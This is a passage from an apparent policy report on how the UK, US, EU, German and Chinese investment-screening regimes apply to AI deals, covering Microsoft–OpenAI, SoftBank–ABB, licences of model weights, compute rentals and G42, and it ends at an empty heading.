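In November, the security review office issued a second prohibition, blocking the Japanese investment group SoftBank from buying the robotics business of the Swiss engineering company ABB. SoftBank had agreed to pay $5.375 billion for the entire business, according to SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business*. Mint's *Why Beijing blocked SoftBank’s $5.4 billion ABB Robotics deal* reports that ABB confirmed the office had made the decision. Officials worried that robot data might go abroad and help train AI models, including those of OpenAI, in which SoftBank is a major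 investor, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *China blocks SoftBank’s US$5.4 billion takeover of engineering group ABB’s robotics division* (2026).

Neither SoftBank, the buyer, nor ABB, the seller, is Chinese, but the connection to China was much clearer than with Manus. China accounts for about 30% of ABB's robotics business, and the division's global headquarters is in Shanghai. EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026) reports that, according to SoftBank, the notice it received on 4 November barred it from buying the division's business in China. The companies are considering a deal that excludes it.

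If SoftBank's description is right, the Chinese authorities do not always claim authority over a whole multinational just because part of it is in China. They could limit their claim to ABB's Chinese business because it was still operating there. In Manus's case, an order limited to what remained in China would have let Meta keep nearly everything it had bought.

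## Microsoft and OpenAI: influence through investment, compute supply and contract rights

Meta bought Manus outright, so China had a purchase to undo. Microsoft has never bought OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, but Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in March 2025 that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. Microsoft had built up this influence since 2019 through investment, computing contracts and rights to OpenAI's technology.

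The finding comes from the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision on whether the regulator had power to review the partnership under merger control. The CMA was concerned that Microsoft might restrict its rivals' access to OpenAI's models, and did not consider national security. The levels of influence it used are still useful here because the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* has almost the same test of material influence. The CMA read the companies' internal documents, so it could compare Microsoft's formal rights with what happened in practice, but it removed many passages from the published version at the companies' request.

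### Three investments and an exclusive supplier

The partnership began four months after OpenAI, then a nonprofit, set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The CMA gives this sequence up to its decision:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion, becomes the exclusive cloud provider and gets a right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board |
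| March 2021 | Microsoft invests about $2 billion more (by subtraction from the published total) |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests $10 billion more under a contract that runs to 2030, without the right to appoint a director |
| December 2023 | Microsoft gets a non-voting observer on the nonprofit's board |
| July 2024 | Microsoft gives up the observer |
| October 2024 | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion from several investors, including Microsoft |
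| January 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new computing capacity becomes a right of first refusal |

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had few formal powers over it. Its voting rights gave it little beyond the usual protections for financial investors, and it never used its right to appoint a director. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company that managed OpenAI.

The commercial contracts gave Microsoft much more. It had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, which OpenAI could still use itself. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had publicly defined as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI also had to host all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

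### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before the public announcement. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft publicly offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. By the evening of 21 November, OpenAI had announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would be replaced.

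Microsoft acted in those five days without using a vote, a veto or a board seat. Its offer was credible because it already had most of what the staff would need to continue their work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that month that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", and that Microsoft also had the people, computing power and data. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, includes his remark.

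These events led the CMA to open its investigation on 8 December. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver". The board had not dismissed Altman because of Microsoft, and Microsoft had little direct contact with the board afterwards. Microsoft gave its views on the new directors only through Altman, and the CMA did not consider Microsoft's role decisive.

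The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it also gave weight to the pressure from staff and executives. These two influences are hard to separate, because Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made the threat by hundreds of them to resign much more serious.

### The line between influence and control

British merger law recognises three levels of control. An investor has material influence if it can affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy, and a controlling interest if it has legal control. "Policy" means the company's strategic direction and its behaviour in the market. An investor that can stop an AI developer from licensing a model to a rival would influence the developer's policy. One that can choose all the developer's licensees and set its research plans would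 probably have de facto control.

The CMA found no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. Each covers a range, so an investor can gain a great deal of power and still have only material influence.

A rise from one level of control to the next can itself count as a merger. The CMA dated Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI to 2019, and Microsoft agreed. The CMA had not investigated then because the AI sector was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time it did, the period for reviewing the 2019 change had passed.

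The CMA had another chance to investigate in February 2023, when Microsoft sent it a briefing note on the new $10 billion investment agreement. It decided not to, because it thought Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since the $1 billion investment in 2019 and the new contracts did not give Microsoft a higher level of control. The only question left in 2025 was whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

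### How much weight the CMA gave to compute

When a developer depends on a supplier, the CMA considers whether the dependence lets the supplier influence or control the developer's commercial policy. OpenAI's demand for computing power grew rapidly during the partnership, and for most of that time OpenAI had to get all its computing power from Microsoft. Internal documents and OpenAI's evidence suggested that Microsoft could use this dependence to put significant pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

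The January 2025 changes weakened this hold. Microsoft still had the first chance to supply new capacity, but OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply. OpenAI could also build more capacity with other partners, mainly for research and training, so it could pursue the Stargate data-centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. Microsoft kept its exclusive right to run OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses the models. The CMA concluded that, even after these changes, Microsoft could still use compute to exert "a high degree of influence".

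The evidence on funding and intellectual property supported the same conclusion. The CMA found instances in which Microsoft used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a collaboration with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Around the same time, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into Apple devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make that deal.

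OpenAI changed its account during the investigation. At first it denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it. In September 2024, it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them to put pressure on OpenAI. The companies were renegotiating their relationship around that time, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to emphasize this pressure.

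The CMA nevertheless found that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had found new investors, obtained computing power from others and sought business with third parties, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. It also decided which models to develop. Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers. The nonprofit's board had grown from four members to ten, most of them independent. Because Microsoft's influence had not risen to de facto control, there was no merger for the CMA to review.

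### Criticism of the finding

Some critics argued that government pressure on regulators to promote growth may have influenced the decision, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reports that Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a campaign group, also criticised the decision. The law firm Macfarlanes questioned why an investigation mainly about jurisdiction had taken 15 months, and noted that material terms of the partnership had changed during that time.

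Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, answered that the regulator had looked at the evidence "in the round", including the recent changes. ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reports that he also warned that the finding concerned only jurisdiction. The CMA never decided whether the partnership harmed competition. The formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, but the investigation had begun in 2023.

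The CMA's published reasons are enough to explain the result without assuming political pressure. But outsiders cannot fully test those reasons, because the CMA redacted many details of how Microsoft used its influence.

The timing of the assessment is a more serious weakness. The CMA asked whether Microsoft "currently" controlled OpenAI's policy, and relied in particular on contract changes announced six weeks before the decision. If Microsoft had gained control in 2023 and given it up in January 2025, the finding would have been the same. Companies under investigation could therefore loosen their terms to avoid a review. Tightening them again might count as a new increase in control, but the regulator would have to notice the change and open a new investigation.

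### What American regulators found

The FTC report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It does not find that any company broke the law. FTC staff left many companies unnamed, so it is often unclear which partnership had a particular contract term.

All three cloud companies invested in a developer that promised to spend money on their services. Staff took these figures from public reports:

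| Partnership | Investment | Developer's cloud spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The Amazon commitment excludes anything Anthropic promised in return for the latest $4 billion of investment. Staff call this arrangement "circular spending" because much of the money returns to the investor as revenue. The arrangement also limits the investor's losses. One cloud company noted that if its partner defaulted, it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself. The developer remains committed to a supplier that is also a shareholder.

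In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the developer, and a cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. An investor with such rights can object before the developer commits itself, even without a veto. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. One director, apparently the investor Reid Hoffman, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, although Microsoft never used its own right to appoint a director.

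Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, including model specifications and development methods. At least one involved an exchange of employees, whom one company described as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. A document showed that one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One cloud company also received weekly data on revenue trends.

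Little of this would appear on a share register. Public reports indicate that Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no voting rights. Such shares would count toward the British thresholds but not the German ones, which depend on voting rights.

The report also gives a reason to be cautious about the January 2025 contract changes, which is that a developer free to leave its supplier may need a long time to do so if its software depends on particular chips and cloud services. Code changes suggest that OpenAI was still moving to Azure in December 2020, 17 months after it agreed to do so. According to the FTC, Lina Khan, then its chair, warned that these partnerships could create lock-in.

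### The October 2025 recapitalisation

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI put its for-profit business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Such a company must pursue a social or environmental mission alongside its financial goals. *Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership* (Mohamed, 2025) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, according to the companies' joint statement (2025). Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, it would have been 32.5%. Both figures count convertible interests as already converted, so they do not show how many votes Microsoft had.

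The companies changed their contracts at the same time, and again in April 2026:

| Subject | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, but not for AGI | Exclusive until AGI, with access to models through 2032 even after AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| New computing capacity | Microsoft has a right of first refusal | No such right, but OpenAI must buy $250 billion more of Azure services | Azure remains the main cloud |
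| OpenAI's API | Only on Azure | Only on Azure until AGI | Any cloud |
| Effect of AGI | OpenAI alone decides when it has arrived | An expert panel must verify OpenAI's declaration | No effect on the licence |

In October 2025, Microsoft gave up some power over OpenAI's computing supply and gained a longer and broader licence. Fortune describes OpenAI's sole power to declare AGI as possible leverage, because a declaration could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. OpenAI lost that leverage when it accepted the expert panel and agreed to give Microsoft access to models developed after AGI.

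Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But the companies did not count model weights, model architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models as research. Microsoft could therefore keep its rights to the weights after losing those to the methods used to develop them. It also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

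OpenAI also gained the freedom to develop some products with other companies, release the weights of certain models, and offer its API to American national security customers on any cloud. But its $250 billion commitment to Azure meant that Microsoft would remain a very large supplier even without an exclusive right.

Microsoft may have obtained the better licence partly because OpenAI wanted its support for the reorganisation. In October 2024, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position over the proposed restructuring to increase its influence. The CMA described the right in question as a type of financial investor protection, but thought that the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. A year later, Microsoft announced its support for the restructuring and its new licence in the same statement. The companies have not said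 that Microsoft gave its support in exchange for the licence. Even so, an investor protection that looks routine at the time of investment can become valuable if the company later needs to reorganise.

### Looser ties in 2026

The April 2026 changes ended Microsoft's exclusivity. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally launch on Azure first. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud prompted the renegotiation, because Microsoft feared the plan might breach their contract. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

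OpenAI also relies less on Microsoft for money. In late March it completed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion, according to Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights*. The investors included Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and MGX. If OpenAI issued new shares for the full amount, an investor that held 27% and bought none of them would have been left with about 23%. Microsoft took part in the round, so its stake may now be above or below 25%.

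OpenAI remains a very large customer of Microsoft. It brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). That gives OpenAI some leverage of its own, because Microsoft would find it hard to replace that revenue.

### If the investor had been foreign

Microsoft and OpenAI are both American, so CFIUS had no foreign investor to review in their partnership. Suppose instead that a foreign cloud company had acquired the same rights over a British developer, or over an American developer with critical technology. If today's screening laws had applied throughout, and CFIUS had not already cleared the investor to take control, the results would probably have been as follows:

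| Change | Could UK ministers review it? | Could CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 investment and exclusive supply | Yes, because of material influence | Probably, because of the right to appoint a director |
| January 2023 investment | Only if it crossed a share or voting threshold | Only if it brought control or new rights |
| November 2023 job offers | No | No |
| December 2023 board observer | No | Probably |
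| October 2025 recapitalisation | Possibly | Possibly |
| April 2026 loss of exclusivity | No | No |

The table covers Microsoft's power over OpenAI but not its licence to use OpenAI's technology. UK ministers could review the longer licence of October 2025 separately, as a greater right to use an asset. CFIUS probably could not, because a licence alone gives Microsoft neither control of OpenAI nor the shareholder rights that make a minority stake reviewable.

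Under British merger control, the CMA can review a rise from material influence to de facto control, but the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* has no separate test for that rise. Even if the CMA had found that Microsoft gained control in 2023, that finding alone would not have created a trigger event under the Act. Ministers could still have used their look-back power to review the 2019 investment, until July 2024 at the latest.

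Whether the recapitalisation crossed a screening threshold depends on its legal form and on Microsoft's voting rights. If OpenAI Group was a new company, Microsoft's stake rose from nothing to about 27%, crossing the UK's 25% threshold. If OpenAI converted an existing company, Microsoft's economic share fell, but its voting share may have risen because the old agreement had limited its votes to a few subjects. If the new shares carried ordinary votes in proportion to the 27%, Microsoft would have crossed the 25% voting threshold in the UK and the 20% and 25% thresholds in Germany without investing new money.

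EU officials could take Microsoft's leverage as a supplier into account, but they would first have to show that exchanging old interests for new shares was an investment. CFIUS would look for control, a board seat or other new rights. The companies' statement mentions none of these, so an official would need to read the shareholders' agreement.

SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi are foreign investors in OpenAI. CFIUS's power to review their part in the March 2026 round depends on the rights they received and on whether OpenAI works with critical technology or sensitive data, neither of which can be inferred from the size of the round.

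The growth in OpenAI's need for computing power would not have triggered a review under any of these laws. A supplier gains much more power over a small laboratory when the laboratory comes to need whole data centres, even if their contract stays the same. A government that reviewed Microsoft's first investment could have required it to let OpenAI buy computing power elsewhere whenever Microsoft could not meet demand, much as Microsoft agreed to do in January 2025. But officials would have had to see a risk in 2019, when the CMA did not think the partnership was worth investigating.

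## Licences and rented compute: access without buying a company

Microsoft could use OpenAI's models under a licence without owning OpenAI. British ministers can review such a licence as an acquisition in its own right. The first deal they prohibited under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, in July 2022, was a university's licence of technology to a company in Beijing.

### The Manchester licence

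The University of Manchester had developed SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, two "vision chips" that process images on the sensor itself. The chips could help produce a new generation of autonomous robots with civilian and military uses, according to Taylor Wessing's *NSIA bites first transaction blocked* (2022). The university agreed to license the intellectual property to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which would be able to develop, test, make, use and sell products based on it without buying shares in any company.

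The UK government published three reasons for stopping the deal: the technology had civilian and military uses, someone could use it to build capabilities that might threaten national security, and the risk would arise once the buyer received the intellectual property. The notice identifies the grant of the licence as the trigger event. It does not allege anything about Beijing Infinite Vision's intentions.

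Ropes & Gray's *Asset deal under NSIA scrutiny not so voluntary after all* reports that officials learned of the licence through a voluntary notification, and calls it unexpected that the first prohibition fell on such a deal. The outcome might discourage other universities from notifying, but a university that stays silent risks a call-in up to five years later, after it has handed over the technology and spent the fees.

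In January 2023, within six months of making the order, the government clarified the university's obligations regarding its employees and let it share the technology in certain circumstances with ministers' agreement (UK Government, *Publication of notice of final order variation*, 2023). The ban on the licence stayed. Academics publish, collaborate and change jobs, so an order about technology soon restricts what particular people may discuss. An AI laboratory would have the same difficulty.

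Ministers used the power again in June 2023, when they allowed a University of Southampton licence to Voyis Imaging on conditions, according to Paul Hastings' *UK blocks transfer of graphene assets on national security grounds*. The Versarien order, the only prohibition of 2025–26, went further than the Manchester one. It covered the company's own graphene assets and those "available for use" through its access to British industry and universities, according to the UK Government's *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc*. None of these three orders concerned model weights.

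### The test for assets

The Manchester order rests on section 9 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, which covers any new right to use an asset or direct its use, even if the holder could already do so to a lesser extent.

"Use" includes exploiting, altering, manipulating, disposing of or destroying the asset. A company that is allowed to fine-tune a model but not to sell access to it therefore still has control of the weights in this sense. The right doesn't have to be exclusive. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act* guidance for universities and research organisations gives the example of a company that joins a research project with an academic institution and takes up an option for a non-exclusive licence to the results. Taking up the option is an acquisition that ministers can call in.

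Intellectual property and software qualify for UK screening only if someone uses them in connection with activities in the UK or to supply people there. A British developer's model weights would normally qualify, as would those of an American model with British customers. Ministers could therefore in theory review a licence between two foreign companies, although they might struggle to enforce an order.

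Read literally, the test is broad enough to cover a business that downloads openly published weights, because the business acquires a right to use them. The Act exempts individuals who acquire most kinds of asset for purposes outside their work, but it has no general exemption for businesses. In practice, ministers need a reasonable suspicion of a risk to national security, and they would rarely have one about a single download of something anyone can obtain. They can also exempt further kinds of transaction by regulation.

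### Four transfers of model weights

Suppose a British developer has a model that finds flaws in industrial software, and a foreign engineering company wants to use it. Four kinds of transfer would probably have these results:

| Transfer | Is there a trigger event? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A licence to run the weights | Yes | Clear from the Act and the Manchester order |
| Delivery of a copy | Yes with a new licence, uncertain under an old one | Partly untested |
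| A later widening of the licence | Yes, if the licensee gains new rights | Clear in principle |
| Transfer from a UK subsidiary to its foreign parent | Probably | Untested |

A licence to run a model's weights is the same as the Manchester case except for the technology. It is less clear whether the Act covers a customer that only sends questions to the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The customer has a contractual right and gets some use out of the weights, but it cannot copy or alter them. Ministers could argue that this is enough for the Act to apply, and would be more likely to try if the contract also let the customer decide who else could use the model.

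**Delivery of a copy.** If the developer grants the licence and sends the file on the same day, the date of the trigger event is clear. Suppose instead that the licence is signed in January 2027 and the company asks for its copy in 2033. If the grant was the trigger event, the five-year limit has expired. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* supports treating the grant as the trigger, because under Schedule 1 a person already holds a conditional right if the condition is within that person's control. Ministers could reply that nobody is "able" to use weights before receiving them. Their case would be stronger if delivery needed the developer's consent, because the company would not have held the right until the developer agreed.

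According to the UK Government, an agreement on intellectual property that does not yet exist can already be a contemplated acquisition, which could include a licence to all of a developer's future models. Each new model is arguably a new asset too, so ministers might be able to review its delivery separately. A thief who copies the weights acquires no right to them, so the Act probably doesn't apply to the theft.

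The words "to a greater extent" cover a licence that is later widened. If the first licence allows internal testing and an amendment adds commercial use, the amendment is a new trigger event, even if ministers cleared the original licence. This rule is stricter than the one for material influence over a company, which an investor can gain only once. But the licensee must acquire new rights, so a company that already has unlimited rights doesn't cause a trigger event by going from a thousand queries a day to ten million.

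A foreign group might own the British developer and have the weights copied to its headquarters. Schedule 1 treats the parent as already holding its subsidiary's rights, so the group could argue that nothing has changed. Section 10 of the Act partly answers this by treating a transfer as an acquisition even when the recipient was already deemed to hold the right. That leaves the question of whether the parent can now use the weights to a greater extent. In practice it can, because it previously had to go through the subsidiary's directors and staff, who were subject to British orders, and now it can run the model itself. A court might still decide that the parent's deemed rights were as extensive as its new ones.

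The planned exemption for internal reorganisations would not affect this transfer, because asset transfers are already outside the duty to notify. The practical problem is that the transfer would be hard to detect, since copying a file between two offices of the same group leaves no public record.

American and EU rules are much narrower here. CFIUS probably cannot review a licence or a purchase of weights alone, and the EU regulation applies only to investments in a company.

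### From owning a data centre to renting by the hour

A foreign developer that wants to use 10,000 AI chips in another country can buy a data-centre company, lease a whole building, reserve a cluster (a large group of connected chips) from a cloud provider, or pay for cloud time as needed. Each successive option gives the developer less control over the site, though it might train the same model with any of them.

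| Arrangement | What the customer controls | UK review? | CFIUS review? | EU regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the operator | Building, power, equipment and staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leasing a whole facility | Entry to the building and usually its own chips | Yes | Sometimes | Usually not |
| Reserving a cluster | What particular chips do during the contract | Probably | Generally not | Generally not |
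| Buying cloud time | Its own software and data | Doubtful | No | No |

**Leasing a facility.** A tenant of a whole building normally decides who enters and what equipment to install, while the landlord keeps the freehold and perhaps the power connection. In the UK, land counts as an asset and a lease is a right to use it, so ministers can call in the lease for review. The Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* policy statement says ministers are mainly interested in land that is, or is near, a sensitive site such as critical national infrastructure. The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Ministers may also consider what the tenant plans to do with the land.

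CFIUS can review a long-term lease if the tenant takes over an existing business and makes substantially all the decisions about it, as an owner would. Leasing an empty hall and filling it with chips does not meet that test, although CFIUS's separate real estate rules may apply if the hall is near a military base. Under the EU regulation, the tenant's new installation might count as a greenfield investment, and governments do not have to require authorisation for those.

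When a customer reserves a cluster, the provider still owns the chips, maintains them and can switch them off. The customer decides what runs on them and has exclusive use of them, often for a year or more. A government would worry more about what the customer was training, or about domestic developers being left without capacity, than about sabotage of the site.

Ministers could reasonably argue that they can review such a contract. Chips are moveable property, and the UK Government describes a close parallel, in which a research centre gains the use of another organisation's laboratory equipment and software, as an acquisition of control over an asset. However, a provider usually promises a quantity of computing power and can swap one rack for another, so the customer could argue that it has bought a service and has no right in relation to any particular chip. That argument is weak when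 the contract identifies a dedicated cluster, but strong for cloud time, where a job may run on different machines every hour.

Chips outside the UK count as an asset only if someone uses them in connection with activities or customers in the UK. The government thinks the UK relies almost entirely on overseas data centres for its AI, according to Legal 500, so some foreign clusters would meet this test. Chips in Norway that a foreign developer rented for work with no connection to the UK would not meet it.

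Under the planned British rules on data centres, customers will still have no duty to notify the government, even if they rent everything an operator has.

### Export controls and customer checks

For years, a foreign company could often rent advanced American chips that it could not legally have imported, because remote use of a chip did not normally count as exporting it. The November 2026 export rule addresses part of this gap. It covers the supply of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. To comply, a data-centre operator must find out who its large customers are and where they are based.

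In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader duty of this kind, under which American cloud providers would verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report those that trained powerful AI models. It does not appear to have finalised the proposal. Neither the UK nor the EU appears to have a general rule requiring cloud providers to identify customers who rent large amounts of AI compute.

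Both have export controls on military and dual-use technology, which can cover files sent abroad as well as physical equipment. The UK Government runs export licensing and investment screening separately, so a company may need both an export licence and clearance under the screening law for the same transfer. Ministers do take export licences into account when they decide whether to call in an asset deal. British export lists do not appear to name model weights, so a model would need a licence only if it fell under another entry.

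Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* describes another British bill, which would bring data centres under cyber security regulation for the first time, with the communications regulator Ofcom in charge. It would cover sites with an IT load of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for its own needs, wherever the operator is established. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed adding a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government resisted the amendment. The bill is mainly meant to protect data centres from attackers, and it would do little to stop customers from renting compute for dangerous purposes.

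### Microsoft's investment in G42

Governments and companies can also set conditions on access by agreement. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in return for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. G42 would run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud and was expected to gain access to advanced American chips and models. American politicians had been worried about G42's links to China.

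CFIUS had no role, because it reviews foreign investment in American businesses and this was an American investment in a foreign one. The US government's influence came mainly from export licences, which Microsoft needed to ship advanced chips to the Emirates. Microsoft said a binding agreement, with assurances to both governments, supported the partnership. In an interview with Reuters that May, Smith said that if G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. The reported commitments included removing Chinese equipment and checking the identity of customers.

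These conditions cover things that a review of the share purchase might have missed, such as who may rent the chips and whose network equipment connects them. They also still apply after the deal closes. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had obtained further licences for chips in the Emirates, so Washington had more than one chance to decide whether it was satisfied.

The agreement's weak point is enforcement, because Microsoft is both a shareholder in G42 and its supplier, and would lose business if it accused G42 of a breach. The companies do not appear to have published the full agreement, so outsiders cannot check what it requires. The US government can threaten to refuse the next export licence, but that threat is useful only while G42 needs more chips. It would be much less useful against a partner that already had a copy of the weights and enough hardware to run them.

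### Whether screening should cover large access contracts

The case for extending screening is that a contract can give a foreign company the same capability as a takeover. If a government would block the sale of an AI developer, it makes little sense to let the buyer license a full copy of the developer's best model without notifying officials. British ministers can already call in such a licence, but they have to learn of it through a voluntary notification or their own monitoring.

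UK ministers can require notification of specified asset acquisitions without a new Act, by making regulations under section 6 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*. The regulations could cover the weights of certain models or leases of certain data centres, but the description of any intellectual property would have to include its use in a specified British activity.

One objection to screening compute rentals is the delay. Officials took an average of 13 working days to accept a voluntary notification in 2025–26, up from eight the year before, according to Clifford Chance. The initial review can take another 30 working days, so a developer that wanted a cluster for a three-month training run might wait about two months for permission. The median deal that ended in a final order took 122 working days from notification. Rather than wait, many customers would rent chips in another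 country.

A review before signing is also a poor guide to what the customer will do later. The customer might reserve a cluster for weather forecasting but use it to train a model for cyber attacks, or resell the capacity. An export rule based on how the chips are used, or a duty on the provider to keep checking its customers, can respond to such changes. The provider can also cut off a cloud customer within minutes, so a mistake at the start does less harm.

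That last point does not apply to weights, because the developer cannot switch off a copy that a licensee already holds. Prior approval is therefore much easier to justify for the delivery of powerful weights than for cloud time, even if it delays some harmless deals. Long leases fall between the two, because a government can take back a building, but the tenant may have finished training by then.

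Ministers can already control some leases without extending the duty to notify. When they approve the purchase of a sensitive facility, they can require the new owner to get permission before it leases or licenses parts of the site, as Dechert notes. Such a condition could also cover a reserved cluster, if ministers worded it broadly enough. But it would apply only to sites whose purchase they had reviewed, so a foreign customer could still rent compute elsewhere.

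## How the regimes compare and how thresholds can be designed

The cases so far involve different companies, years and kinds of deal, so they are a poor basis for comparing the regimes. An invented example puts the same investor through all of them. A foreign group owns two investment funds outright, and the first fund holds 9% of an AI developer. The other shareholders are founders, employees and small investors, none of whom has more than 10%. Over several years, seven things happen:

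1. The first fund raises its stake to 19%.
2. It raises the stake to 26%.
3. It raises the stake to 49%.
4. The developer lets the fund send an observer to board meetings.
5. The second fund buys 9%.
6. The group inserts a holding company between itself and the two funds, in a country where it had no company before.
7. The developer licenses its model weights to another company in the group.

In this example, the developer is on each regime's list of sensitive companies, each share carries one vote, and the first three steps bring no special rights. In the American version, the developer makes a critical technology that needs a licence for export to the group's country. Every government clears whatever it reviews. CFIUS decides at 26% that the fund has control. This is plausible because, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Shifts Focus of Critical Technology Mandatory Notifications to Export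 Controls*, CFIUS has long read "control" as something closer to "substantial influence".

The table gives the probable results. "Outside" means outside investment screening, since other laws may still apply.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | EU regulation | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% to 19% | Outside: no control or new rights | Discretionary, if it brings material influence | Outside: below 20% | Unclear: depends on influence and national thresholds | Unclear: depends on influence |
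| 19% to 26% | Mandatory: brings control | Mandatory: passes 25% | Mandatory: reaches 20% and 25% | Probably mandatory: effective participation | Probably mandatory: material influence |
| 26% to 49% | Outside: CFIUS already cleared control | Usually outside: no threshold in between | Mandatory: reaches 40% | Unclear: national law decides on repeat filings | Unclear: no known further threshold |
| Board observer | Outside: CFIUS already cleared control | Outside: fund already had material influence | Outside: no purchase of votes | Unclear: new right but no new money | Unclear: fund already had actual control |
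| Second fund buys 9% | Unclear: exemption does not cover a sister fund | Mandatory: group's total passes 50% | Mandatory: group's total reaches 50% | Unclear: no EU rule for adding holdings | Unclear: group passes 50% but already had control |
| New holding company | Unclear: exemption may cover the first fund's owner | Mandatory: its stake goes from 0% to 58% | Mandatory: companies are not all in one country | Probably mandatory: new third country | Unclear: same ultimate owner |
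| Licence of the weights | Outside: no business changes hands | Discretionary: new right to use an asset | Probably outside: no votes change hands | Outside: no investment in the developer | Unclear: export controls may apply instead |

Germany requires four filings, the UK three and the United States one. No regime clearly requires a filing for the board observer or the licence, although the licence could give the group a full copy of the model.

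The American results depend heavily on the order of events. If the developer had offered the observer seat while the fund held 9%, the fund would have had to file, because eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* covers a change in an existing investor's rights that could turn its holding into a covered investment. The fund does not have to file for the same seat after CFIUS has cleared control.

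American rules are unusually explicit about licences. CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301*, an unofficial copy of the CFIUS rules, gives two examples of deals that fall outside the control rules. In one, a foreign company contracts to buy an American manufacturer's whole annual output of armoured personnel carriers. In the other, it licenses the technology to make them. By the same reasoning, a foreign company could reserve all of an American operator's computing capacity or license a developer's best model without a CFIUS review of control.

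The EU column has many unclear entries because the regulation sets only minimum rules, which national laws will fill in by January 2028. Boewe reports that Germany has announced it will apply them early, so the German column may change before then. The Chinese entries are unclear because they concern the duty to file, and the Manus order shows that officials may intervene without explaining whether the buyer should have filed.

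### Levels, steps and running totals

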